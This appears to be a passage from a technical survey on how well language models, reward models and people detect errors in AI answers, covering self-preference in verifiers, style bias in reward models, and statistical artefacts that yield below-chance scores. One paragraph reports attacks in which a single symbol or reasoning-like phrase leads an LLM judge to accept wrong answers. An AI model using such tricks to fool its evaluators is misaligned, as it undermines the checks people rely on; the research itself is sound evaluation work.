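A model that has learned a false fact is likely to rely on it again when it checks an answer. For example, a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia may pass the answer "Sydney" and flag "Canberra". On questions like this, its J would be −1.

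Several studies show that verifiers accept errors more readily when the errors are their own or come from a similar model. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models each checked their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each verifier worked in a fresh context and wasn't told which model had produced the answers. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, all six verifiers accepted their own errors more readily, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53.

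An odds ratio compares one kind of error with another, so it can't show by itself that a detector is below chance. Suppose a verifier accepts half of other models' errors. If the odds ratio is 2.32, it accepts 70% of its own errors, so its recall on them is 30%. If the odds ratio is 8.53, it accepts about 90%, and its recall is about 10%. If the verifier also flags 20% of correct answers, a recall of 30% is above chance and a recall of 10% is below it.

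A model can accept nearly all its own errors and still flag errors more often than correct answers. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) gives counts for a version of Llama 3.1-70B that checked its own solutions to 500 maths problems. It accepted 100 of its 115 wrong solutions, so its recall was only 13%. It also accepted all 385 correct solutions, so its J was 0.13.

The effect extends to related models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that verifiers tend to accept wrong solutions from their own model family, and that they accept more wrong solutions the more closely their own solutions resemble the solver's. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from checks by a model of another family. Adding more verifiers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review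 of research on verifiers, cites a finding that the errors of nine leading models overlap so much that their nine votes are worth about two independent ones.

Orgad and colleagues report a detector whose overall AUROC is below 0.5. They tested detectors on answers from Mistral-7b-instruct, a small open model. Its tasks were trivia questions, maths problems, and sentences from Winobias, which tests whether models rely on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. The table gives AUROCs. The "exact answer" versions of the detectors use only the words that contain the answer.

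| Detector | Trivia | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| p(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The 0.40 on Winobias has a reported uncertainty of ±0.021, so noise is an unlikely explanation. When asked about its own answers, the model gave wrong ones a higher probability of being true than correct ones. A probe on the same model's activations reached 0.92, so those activations contained information that could separate the two. On the same test, p(True) scored 0.59 and 0.63 for Llama 3-8b-instruct, so the reversal does not come from the questions alone.

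A model that used a stereotype to choose its answer might well use it again to check the answer. That would explain the AUROC of 0.40, but these AUROCs cannot confirm it. The studies of self-checking establish that verifiers favour errors from themselves and similar models, but not why. Verifiers might share the false beliefs that led to the errors, or they might favour wording that they would be likely to produce themselves. Rewriting the wrong answers in another model's style, without changing their content, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

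### Wrong answers with better presentation

Detectors can also rate an answer as correct because it is well presented. Much of the evidence comes from reward models, which score answers to help train language models. They are built to do more than find errors, but one that scores a wrong answer above a correct one fails in the same way an error detector would.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of GPT-4o answers, one correct and one wrong. For general questions, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors to make the wrong answer. For maths and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one wrong solution. They prepared each answer in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting such as headings and lists. A reward model succeeds on a pair if it scores the correct answer higher, so guessing succeeds half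 the time.

In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a short correct answer explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

In RM-Bench's Easy pairs, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In Normal pairs, the styles match, and in Hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the correct answer, and the mean of its Easy and Hard scores. The last two rows come from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) and *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

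| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mean of Easy and Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 67.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 61.8 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 63.5 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 83.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 95.6 |

The model in the first row had the highest average score when Liu and colleagues ran the test. It preferred the wrong answer on most Hard pairs, where its accuracy was 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Readers couldn't tell this from its average over all three levels, which was 70.1%.

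A reward model can score below 50% on Hard pairs and still be sensitive to errors. If its scores depended only on style, it would fail on Hard pairs as often as it succeeded on Easy ones, so the two scores would average 50%. The first model's average is 67.8%, so correctness did affect its scores, but style often outweighed it. *Patterning in Practice* trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B that scored 88.7% on Easy maths pairs and 21.4% on Hard ones. Its average is 55%, much closer to the 50% expected from style alone.

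Not every model has this preference. SOLAR seems to favour plainer answers, since it did better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones. The best recent models in the table also score far above 50% on Hard pairs, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports Hard scores between 59.7% and 76.1% for reward models that reason before they score. Some models that researchers still use do worse. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports Hard scores between 44.6% and 60.0% for five reward models. On pairs selected because style conflicted with human preference, the same models agreed with the human choice between 20.3% and 50.7% of the time, though the answer people rejected was not necessarily wrong.

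The most direct evidence that style affects the verdict comes from experiments that hold the content fixed. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), language models compared formatted and plain versions of the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges favour such stylistic changes more often than people do.

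There is less evidence that a confident tone has the same effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states that reward models treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality, but RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so it doesn't test this. Reasoning before judging seems to reduce several biases without eliminating the problem. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), it raised robustness scores from 83–91% to 91–94%, but those ranges exclude the preference for longer answers, which was harder to correct.

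*Checking the Checkers* describes attacks in which a single symbol, or a generic phrase that sounds like the start of reasoning, leads a judge to accept a wrong answer. Llama 3-70B accepted 80.6% of such answers on average, so its recall on them was 19.4%. This is below chance if the judge flags a larger share of correct answers. GPT-4o accepted only 14.6% of the wrong answers.

### Inverting the verdicts

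If a detector is reliably wrong, reversing its verdicts should in principle make it useful. Swapping flags and passes changes recall from r to 1 − r and the false-positive rate from s to 1 − s, so J changes sign. Reversing a ranking changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A, so the AUROC of 0.40 for p(True) on Winobias would become 0.60.

Inverting a detector's output works in practice only if the reversal is real rather than noise, persists on new items, and holds for the whole mixture of items that the detector will read. A detector that does one narrow task could meet these conditions, if someone has checked on labelled data that its J is negative. For example, if a program accidentally swaps the two labels, inversion fully corrects the error. But p(True) had an AUROC of 0.74 on the trivia questions, and inverting it there would give 0.26.

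When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one data set and tested them on another, they reported the larger of AUROC and one minus AUROC, because the signal might be reversed in the new data. Choosing the larger value is a form of inversion that requires labels from the new data set, which a user would not normally have. It also raises the chance level. On a test with 50 errors and 50 correct answers, random scores would average about 0.55 instead of 0.5, so a value slightly above 0.5 is not evidence that a probe works on new data. Their main conclusion does not depend on this choice, because they also compared the probes with a simpler detector and found that most probes added little.

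Inverting a detector's verdicts fails when the detector is below chance on only one type of error. Inverting all the verdicts in the first example gives these results.

| Kind of answer | Flagged before | Flagged after | J before | J after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 80% | – | – |
| Arithmetic error | 60% | 40% | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| Omission | 12% | 88% | −0.08 | 0.08 |

The large loss on arithmetic errors outweighs the small gain on omissions, so overall J falls from 0.16 to −0.16 when there are equal numbers of both errors.

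Reversing the verdicts only on omissions would avoid this loss, but a user would first have to know which answers contain omissions, and someone who knew that would not need the detector. Choosing which verdicts to reverse by error type also leaves no rule for correct answers, which have no error type.

A partial remedy is to predict the error type. Orgad and colleagues sorted answers to trivia questions by how they varied over 30 resamples, and trained probes to predict the category from the model's activations. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 in identifying questions where the model produced many different answers. The errors that most need special treatment, where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, were among the hardest to identify, with an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.67.

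Users can sometimes see a feature that often accompanies the error type, such as unanimous resamples. Suppose a model gives 700 correct and 300 wrong answers. Resamples are unanimous for 504 of the correct answers (72%) and for 60 of the wrong ones, which are the self-consistent errors. Inverting semantic entropy flags these 564 answers, of which 10.6% are wrong, and passes the remaining 436, of which 55% are wrong. It catches all 60 self-consistent errors but misses the other 240 errors. Inverting the scores only among the unanimous answers changes nothing, because they all have the same entropy. Separating the 60 errors from the 504 correct answers requires new information, such as a second model's activations.

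Users can also see a difference in style, but in practice they know only which answer is more elaborate, not whether the pair is Easy or Hard. Reversing the first Skywork model's choice whenever the styles differed would raise its Hard accuracy from 46.6% to 53.4% but lower its Easy accuracy from 89.0% to 11.0%.

Milder corrections can have a similar downside. *Patterning in Practice* reweighted the Gemma reward model's training examples and retrained it to rely less on length and formatting. These are some of the results on RM-Bench.

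| Kind of request | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 90.5 | 65.5 | 29.9 | 65.9 |
| Maths | 88.7 | 77.3 | 21.4 | 35.2 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 96.3 | 52.2 | 74.9 | 89.1 |

For general questions, the correction raised the Hard score from well below chance to well above it, but lowered the score on Easy pairs by 25 points. The largest loss, 44 points, was on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For these requests, the correct answer is a full reply and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually shorter, so length had been a useful clue.

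The researchers then set separate targets for each kind of request. The Easy score on harmless requests fell by only 1.7 points. The Hard score over all requests rose by 10.2 points, compared with 14.2 for the simpler correction, and accuracy on another test of reward models fell by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler correction. This is possible because correct and wrong answers to a maths problem respond to the same kind of request, whereas only wrong answers have an error type.

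## Low scores produced by small samples or by the test itself

A score below chance can have causes other than the detector. A small test can produce one by luck, and a badly designed test can produce one every time. Inverting the detector's verdicts would not help in either case.

### Sampling noise

A coin-flipper is right on each item with probability ½, so the standard deviation of its accuracy on n items is √(0.25/n). On 35 items that is 8.5 percentage points, and a coin-flipper will get 14 or fewer right, an accuracy of 40% or lower, about one time in six. On 1,000 items the standard deviation is 1.6 points.

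*Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric imaging, cites a finding that classifiers reached 70% accuracy on small two-class data sets whose labels carried no information. Random guessing on such data is just as likely to produce 30% accuracy as 70%.

For J, the noise comes from both recall (r) and the false-positive rate (s). With n₁ erroneous and n₀ correct items,

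standard error of J = √[r(1 − r)/n₁ + s(1 − s)/n₀].

In the test of 100 answers, the standard error is 0.085, and a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from 0.08 to 0.42. The detector is better than chance, but the interval is too wide to show precisely how much better.

Mistral 7B had an average J of −0.18 over four prompts on ReaLMistake's fact-verification answers, of which 88 were wrong and 52 correct. If that average is treated as a single run, the interval is −0.35 to −0.01, which only just excludes zero.

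The formula fails when a rate is 0 or 1. For a detector with no false flags on 52 correct answers, it treats the false-positive rate as known exactly. A permutation test avoids this problem. It keeps the detector's verdicts fixed, shuffles the reference labels among the items, and recalculates J. After 10,000 shuffles, the share with a J at least as low as the observed one estimates the probability of a score that low by chance.

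Shuffling changes neither the number of errors nor the number of flags, so for yes/no verdicts the hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probabilities. In the test of 100 answers, an average of 18 of the 30 flags would land on wrong answers after shuffling, and the chance of 24 or more doing so is less than 1 in 100.

The same test works for AUROC. For random scores without ties, AUROC has a standard deviation of √[(n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀)], which is 0.13 for 10 erroneous and 10 correct items and 0.04 for 100 of each. It depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 5 correct answers among 200, as in one of the trivia tests of semantic entropy, the standard deviation is also 0.13, the same as with only 10 of each.

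Running the same items again doesn't increase a test's sample size. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* simulated brain scans with nothing to detect and tested each block of data ten times, in different pairings. Average accuracy stayed at 50%, but a binomial test that counted every repetition as new data greatly overstated significance. Similarly, running four prompts on the same 140 answers doesn't produce 560 independent verdicts.

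### Dozens of tests at once

Suppose 72 coin-flippers each judge 50 erroneous and 50 correct items. About 33 of them will have a J below zero. If a researcher tests each one for below-chance discrimination at the 5% level, the researcher should expect three or four significant results, and the chance of at least one is about 0.975 if the results are independent.

Mistral 7B's J had a probability of about 0.02, but ReaLMistake has 72 combinations of model and answer set, any of which could have produced a low value. A simple correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each result would need a probability below 0.05/72, or about 0.0007. Mistral 7B's J is therefore weak evidence of a reversal.

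Detectors with a little skill can also score below zero. If all 72 had a true J of 0.05 and flagged about half of the items, about 20 would still have a negative measured J.

The models are tested on the same items, so their results are not independent. This correlation doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them more likely to occur together. A few odd items can push many models below chance at once, which looks like a shared weakness.

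### Cross-validation that gets everything wrong

Some detectors, such as probes, learn from labelled examples. When examples are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They hold out part of the data, train on the rest, test on the held-out part, and repeat until every item has been tested. Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out a single item each time.

A rule that ignores the content and predicts whichever label is more common in its training data can score below chance under leave-one-out cross-validation. With 10 erroneous and 10 correct items, each prediction is based on the other 19. When the held-out item is erroneous, 10 of those 19 are correct, so the rule predicts "correct". When the held-out item is correct, 10 of the 19 are erroneous, so the rule predicts "error". It is wrong all 20 times, which gives an accuracy of 0% and a J of −1. On new items from a balanced source,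 it would be right half the time.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that this affects ordinary classifiers too. Let μ be the share of erroneous items among N, and let y be 1 if the held-out item is erroneous and 0 if it is correct. The share in the training data is then

(μN − y)/(N − 1).

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the share of erroneous items in the training set is always lower when the held-out item is erroneous. With 10 erroneous and 10 correct items, for example, the share is 9/19 when the held-out item is erroneous and 10/19 when it is correct. Whatever the data, a model that uses this share as its error score therefore has an AUROC of 0, and one that uses the negative of the share has an AUROC of 1.

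Real classifiers can score below chance under leave-one-out because their predictions drift towards the average of the training labels when the features barely predict the labels. Austin and colleagues generated random features and random labels, on which a fair test would give an AUROC of 0.5. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, which drift less, both averaged 0.48. Strong regularisation, a setting that keeps a model simple, lowered logistic regression's score to exactly 0.

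Holding out more items weakens the bias but doesn't remove it. Keeping the mix of labels identical in every training set does. When the classes are equal in size, researchers can do this by holding out one item from each class at a time, which brought the average score on random data back to 0.50. The bias returns when the classes can't be divided evenly among the held-out groups. Holding out five items at a time worked when 20% of the items were positive, but gave AUROCs below 0.45 when 10% were.

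Austin and colleagues therefore propose also dropping a random training item whose label is the opposite of the held-out item's. In the example, every training set would then contain 9 erroneous and 9 correct items. This change restored the score on random data to 0.5.

The bias matters more when the task is hard. On 49 public data sets cut down to 50 items each, rebalancing raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. Several data sets had scored 0 under leave-one-out, and none scored below 0.4 after rebalancing. But in four analyses based on published medical studies, where the models had found a real signal, the gains were only 0.005 to 0.021. Leave-one-out could therefore plausibly explain a score far below chance on a small, hard test, but it is unlikely to explain a modest shortfall in a detector that otherwise works.

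A detector that only follows a prompt learns nothing from the test items, so it does not have this problem. The problem can return if researchers repeatedly hold out some test items and use the rest to choose the threshold or the examples in the prompt.

### Weak signals and skewed results

Scores can be low even with equal numbers of each label. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, found that cross-validated accuracy can fall considerably below chance when samples are small and effects are weak.

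The cause is again that the training and test items come from one fixed pool. Suppose a detector uses one feature, and each class has 12 items, of which 8 are for training and 4 for testing. The difference between the class averages in the whole pool is

D = (8 × training difference + 4 × test difference)/12.

If D is zero, the training difference must be minus half the test difference. The class with the higher average in the test items then has the lower average in the training items, so the detector learns the wrong direction. Etzel (2016), in a blog post also titled *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience*, drew 12 items per class from two barely separated distributions. In one of the three splits the averages were reversed, and a rule based on the training averages got one of eight test items right.

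A large D has the opposite effect, since the training and test items then agree. Jamalabadi and colleagues found that the resulting distribution is lopsided, with the most common accuracy above chance and a tail of results far below it. According to *MVPA 7*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, the average is still at chance but the distribution is not binomial. A binomial test can therefore mislead in both directions, and Jamalabadi and colleagues recommend randomisation tests instead. For a trained detector, the shuffled labels must go through the whole procedure, including training. Leave-one-out then lowers the shuffled scores as well, so an AUROC of 0.23 no longer looks unusual.

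A permutation test rules out luck, but not a mistake in the data. One reader of Etzel's post got about 30% accuracy with the real labels and 50% with shuffled ones. Etzel replied that something had probably gone wrong in the labelling or processing, and advised first checking whether the same analysis could detect something obvious, such as whether a sound had played.

### Anti-learning

Some data sets may themselves cause classifiers to score below chance. In *An Analysis of the Anti-Learning Phenomenon for the Class Symmetric Polyhedron*, Kowalczyk and Chapelle (2005) describe cases in which most algorithms do well on the training items but systematically worse than random on new ones. They call this anti-learning and treat it as a property of the data set, distinct from overfitting.

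The simplest example has two yes/no features, which give four possible items, and an item is erroneous if it has exactly one of the features. If we hold out the item with neither feature, its two closest neighbours have one feature each and are both erroneous, so a method that judges by similarity will wrongly call it erroneous. It will misclassify each of the other three in the same way. A method that considered the rule "exactly one" would get all four right, so *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013) goes too far in claiming that any machine-learning method will fail here.

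*Classification of Anti-learnable Biological and Synthetic Data* (Kowalczyk, 2007) builds larger examples from a game in which one player wins or loses heavily and the others split the offsetting loss or gain equally. With four players, two "win" rounds might be (3, −1, −1, −1) and (−1, 3, −1, −1), and a "loss" round (1, 1, −3, 1). The similarity of two rounds is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The two wins have a similarity of −4 to each other, and each has a similarity of +4 to the loss. Rounds with opposite labels are more similar than rounds with the same label, unless the same player stands out in both. The effect disappears once the training set is large enough to include a round for most players.

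The evidence from natural data is weaker. Kowalczyk's main example uses measurements of 9,857 genes from 25 patients with oesophageal cancer, 11 of whom responded to treatment. In one comparison, all eight classifiers had average AUROCs clearly below 0.5. But with 11 responders and 14 non-responders, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of 0.12, and repeating the cross-validation 20 times did not reduce this sampling variation because it added no patients. The 11 responders also could not be divided evenly among the five groups he used, so if he pooled predictions across groups, the bias that Austin and colleagues describe could account for part of the shortfall.

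Kowalczyk's remedy is to run an extra cross-validation inside the training data and reverse the classifier if it scores below 0.5. This is risky with leave-one-out. On data about patients' reactions to a cancer treatment, Austin and colleagues found strongly regularised models that scored 0 under leave-one-out but close to the best of all the models after rebalancing, so Kowalczyk's rule would have reversed good predictors.

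### Test items that a model has already missed

Researchers who want a hard test sometimes keep only the errors that a particular model missed, which fixes that model's score in advance. Suppose detectors A, B and C each catch 600 of 1,000 errors and flag 15% of correct answers, so all three have a J of 0.45. The researchers keep the 400 errors that A missed and add a random sample of correct answers.

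B resembles A, and caught 480 of the 600 errors that A caught but only 120 of the 400 that A missed. C's verdicts are unrelated to A's, so it catches 60% of the errors in either group.

| Detector | Recall on all errors | Recall on kept errors | J on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, used for selection | 0.60 | 0 | −0.15 |
| B, similar to A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C, unrelated to A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

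A now discriminates worse than chance, and the three equally good detectors appear to differ widely. If the researchers also kept only the correct answers that A had wrongly flagged, A's J would be −1.

These figures assume that A gives the same verdicts every time. If its misses were pure chance, a second run would bring its recall back to 0.60. Most models fall between these two cases, so a selected model's recall will usually be low but not zero.

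The same bias affects comparisons with people. A person who catches half of all errors, independently of A, would still catch half of the kept ones and would seem better than both A and B. This apparent advantage grows if the researchers also discard errors that their experts could not confirm, since that selects for errors people can see.

Kamoi and colleagues used a milder form of selection for ReaLMistake, choosing tasks on which a model writes bad answers. This mainly raises the prevalence of errors, but it can also lower the model's recall on its own answers.

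### Wrong reference labels

Suppose some reference labels are wrong, but the mislabelling has nothing to do with the detector's verdicts once the true state of the item is fixed. Let u be the share of items labelled erroneous that really are, and v the share of items labelled correct that are in fact erroneous. The measured recall is a mixture, ur + (1 − u)s, and the measured false-positive rate is vr + (1 − v)s. Subtracting gives

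measured J = (u − v) × true J.

If labels are better than random, u − v lies between 0 and 1, so the measured J shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign. In the test of 100 answers, flipping a random 10% of the labels in each class would give u = 54/58 and v = 6/42, which would lower J from 0.25 to 0.20. Flipping 20% would lower it to 0.15.

Although J itself does not depend on prevalence, mislabelling distorts it more when few items contain errors. If 5% of items contain errors and 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, half of the items labelled erroneous are actually correct, and the measured J is about half its true value.

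Systematic labelling errors can turn J negative. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 30 of the wrong answers and 10 of the correct ones, for a J of 0.40. Suppose also that the annotators missed 25 subtle errors and labelled those answers correct.

| | Detector flagged | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotators missed 25 errors at random** | | | |
| Labelled erroneous | 15 | 25 | 0.60 |
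| Labelled correct | 25 | 75 | 0.33 |
| **Annotators missed 25 errors that the detector caught** | | | |
| Labelled erroneous | 5 | 25 | 0.20 |
| Labelled correct | 35 | 75 | 0.47 |

The measured J is 0.27 in the first case and −0.27 in the second, although the detector and the number of wrong labels are the same. A detector that finds errors annotators miss is the most likely to get a false score below chance.

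Widely used tests contain enough wrong labels for this to matter. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined four data sets that test whether a text is consistent with its source. Several language models voted on 160 items from each, and two experts re-examined every item on which the vote contradicted the original label, without seeing the vote or the label. They found that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident in a label that contradicted the original, they were right over two thirds of the time.

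This procedure also favours the models. On the summarisation data, the vote differed from 39.4% of the original labels, and the experts sided with the models on 16.9% of all items, which raised the models' accuracy from 60.6% to 77.5%. Nobody checked the items where the vote and the label agreed, though both could be wrong, so the corrections could only raise the models' score. Checking a random sample of these items as well would have removed this bias.

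Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, avoided that problem by having experts check randomly chosen questions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that tests how well language models answer questions, not how well they detect errors, but wrong labels affect it in the same way. The experts found faults in 57 of 100 virology questions, most often a wrong official answer. Counting only the questions without faults raised Llama 3.1 405B's score from 0.57 to 0.93 and its rank from 16th to joint first.

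Faulty labels can also raise scores. In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the official answers, including the wrong ones.

### The best of many prompts

Reporting only the best of many prompts can raise a guesser's score well above chance. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proposes comparing the best score from t prompts with the best score from t random guessers.

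Suppose each guesser judges n items and is right on each with probability p, which here means ½ for a yes/no verdict rather than the prevalence. Let F(k) be the binomial probability that one guesser gets k or fewer right. All t guessers get k or fewer right with probability F(k)ᵗ, so the best of them gets exactly k right with probability F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ. The maximum random baseline is the average of the best accuracy:

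(1/n) × Σ k [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ], summed over k from 0 to n.

With two coin-flippers and two items, let F(k) be the probability that one coin-flipper gets at most k items right. Then F(0) = 1/4, F(1) = 3/4 and F(2) = 1. The better of the two gets no items right with probability 1/16, one with probability 8/16 and both with probability 7/16. Its average accuracy is 69%, although each coin-flipper averages 50%.

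If 10 coin-flippers each judge the same 100 items, the best of them will be right about 57.5% of the time on average, and this is the baseline. If half of the items contain errors, that accuracy corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.15. With 1,000 items, it would take more than 10,000 coin-flippers for the best one to average the same accuracy.

If t independent guessers each label n items, the probability that the best one matches or exceeds an observed accuracy is 1 − F(n × accuracy − 1)ᵗ, where F is the binomial cumulative distribution function for one guesser's number of correct answers. A single coin-flipper gets 60 or more of 100 items right about 3% of the time. The best of 10 coin-flippers does so about 25% of the time, so 60% accuracy from the best of 10 prompts is weak evidence of skill.

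Yauney and Mimno applied the maximum random baseline to 16 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a collection of language-model tests. They gave six small models up to 200 different sets of worked examples and kept the best score for each task. Of 288 results, 255 beat the usual random baseline but only 199 beat the maximum one, so 22% of the apparent successes were no better than the score expected from the best random guesser. Most of these came from a few tasks, including formal fallacies and language identification.

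They also checked whether the chosen prompts still beat chance on held-out items. Exceeding the usual baseline predicted this with an AUROC of 0.67, and exceeding the maximum baseline predicted it with an AUROC of 0.80. The usual baseline was slightly more accurate overall, at 82% against 79%, but mainly because it nearly always predicted that a prompt would beat chance, and most did.

Ten prompts for one model tend to produce the same verdicts on many items, so their scores are not independent. The best prompt therefore gains less from luck than the formula assumes, which makes the baseline somewhat too strict.

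A coin-flip baseline can be too lenient when most items contain errors. It assumes that a guesser is right 50% of the time, but if 80% of items contain errors, a guesser that flags 95% of items at random is right 77% of the time. Choosing the most accurate prompt may then only select the one that flags the most items.

The same calculation applies when someone picks out the lowest score. If 10 detectors guess by coin flip on 100 items, the worst score averages about 42.5%. With 72 detectors, it averages about 38%.

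## Human annotators as a baseline

"Human performance" at detecting errors can mean at least three things. It can mean how well one person agrees with labels that similar people made, the best score that anyone could reach on the test, or the quality of the checking that a detector would replace, done at normal speed for normal pay. Guessing sets a lower limit for error detectors, and papers often print a human score beside it as if that score were the upper limit.

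Human baselines can differ widely depending on who the annotators are and how much time they have. Suppose a junior doctor spends two minutes on each note and catches 40% of the errors, while two specialists spend half an hour per note and each catch 90% of the errors the other labeled. A detector that catches 60% at the same false-positive rate would outperform the junior doctor but count as "worse than humans" in a paper that used the specialists as its baseline.

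People also have flag rates, and they can score below a random baseline for the same reasons as a program.

### Experts on ReaLMistake

The human scores on ReaLMistake measure agreement among people with the same training. The annotators, who were faculty and graduate students, received nine pages of instructions with worked examples, then practised on difficult cases with individual feedback until they understood the rules, which took about two weeks. Marking took about six minutes per answer. To measure human performance, Kamoi and colleagues scored three annotators on 35 answers from each of the six sets. Their F1 ranged from 90% to 100%, higher than the score from flagging every answer on any of the sets.

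With 35 answers per set, these figures are imprecise. On GPT-4's maths problems, the expert's recall was 81.8%, or 18 of 22 errors. The 95% Wilson interval, which works better than the usual formula on small samples, runs from 61% to 93%. Even perfect recall on about 28 errors is compatible with a true recall of 88%.

The experts' lead is still too large to be noise. On GPT-4's fact-verification answers, the percentages are consistent with an expert catching 21 of 22 errors and flagging one of 13 correct answers, which gives a J of 0.88. Claude 3 Opus, the best detector listed earlier for that set, had a J of about 0.2.

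The models worked under different conditions, with a short prompt that defined an error but no practice cases or feedback. Kamoi and colleagues had also removed answers whose correctness the annotators could not settle, although this and other filtering removed only 3.8% of cases. The human score therefore shows that trained people can apply these rules consistently, but not how many errors an untrained person would catch in the same six minutes.

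### Finding wrong labels when several may be right

Agreement is harder to interpret when a question has more than one reasonable answer. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied this in *VARIERR NLI* using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In one example, the text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and annotators judged whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. Two chose "neutral" because the text gives no maximum price, one chose "entailment", and another chose "contradiction".

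The four annotators, three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, labelled 500 items and wrote a reason for every label, which took each of them about 26 hours. At least a month later, they spent about 15 hours each judging whether each reason made sense, including their own, without seeing who had written it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it. In the preprint example, both "entailment" and "contradiction" were errors by this rule.

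Of the 878 labels, 129 (14.7%) were errors. The detectors had to rank the labels from most to least suspect. Two of them, Datamaps and metadata archaeology, use training records. Datamaps trains a small language model on the labels and treats a label as suspect if its average probability over the rounds of training was low. Metadata archaeology compares a label's probabilities over those rounds with those of labels already known to be right or wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead rated how well each reason supported its label.

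One ranking based on people counts how many of the four annotators chose each label, and another uses the choices of 100 crowdworkers from an earlier study. A third, the peer ranking, adds up the approvals that annotators gave to one another's reasons for a label. The last column below ranks labels by the four annotators' count and uses the method only to break ties.

| Ranking method | Average precision (%) | Errors among the top 100 | Average precision with counts first (%) |
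|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.7 | 14.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6 | 21 | 37.6 |
| Metadata archaeology | 17.7 | 18.3 | 44.2 |
| Datamaps | 22.8 | 23.7 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 | 47.4 |
| Choices of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5 | 35 | 49.8 |
| Choices of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 | 40.8 |
| Peer approvals | 46.5 | 47 | 47.8 |

The older detectors did worse than GPT-4 and the human rankings, but none scored below the random row. GPT-3.5 and metadata archaeology came close, with scores about two standard deviations above the average for a random order. With this many labels, that average is 15.3%, slightly more than the prevalence, and the standard deviation is roughly 1.2 points.

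People clearly beat GPT-4 on average precision over the whole list, but barely among the top 100 labels, where the best human ranking found 47 errors and GPT-4 found 46. Part of the lead in average precision comes from how errors are defined. A label counts as an error only if every annotator who chose it changes their mind. The annotators rejected 11.4% of their own reasons. If they did so independently, a label chosen by one annotator would be an error 11.4% of the time, and a label chosen by two only 1.3% of the time. Counting how many annotators chose a label therefore helps predict errors, even if nobody judges whether the label is right.

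The sum of peer approvals includes the number of annotators who support a label, because a label with more supporters has more reasons to approve. GPT-4's score averages over the reasons, so it leaves that number out. When both rankings start from the supporter counts, peers score 47.8% and GPT-4 scores 47.4%. Datamaps scores higher, at 50.4%, although it does not use the written reasons.

The peers had another advantage because they were the same four people whose reconsidered judgments defined the errors. The peer ranking excluded each person's verdicts on their own reasons, but all four had labelled the same items and read the same explanations.

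### Clinicians and a hard set of medical answers

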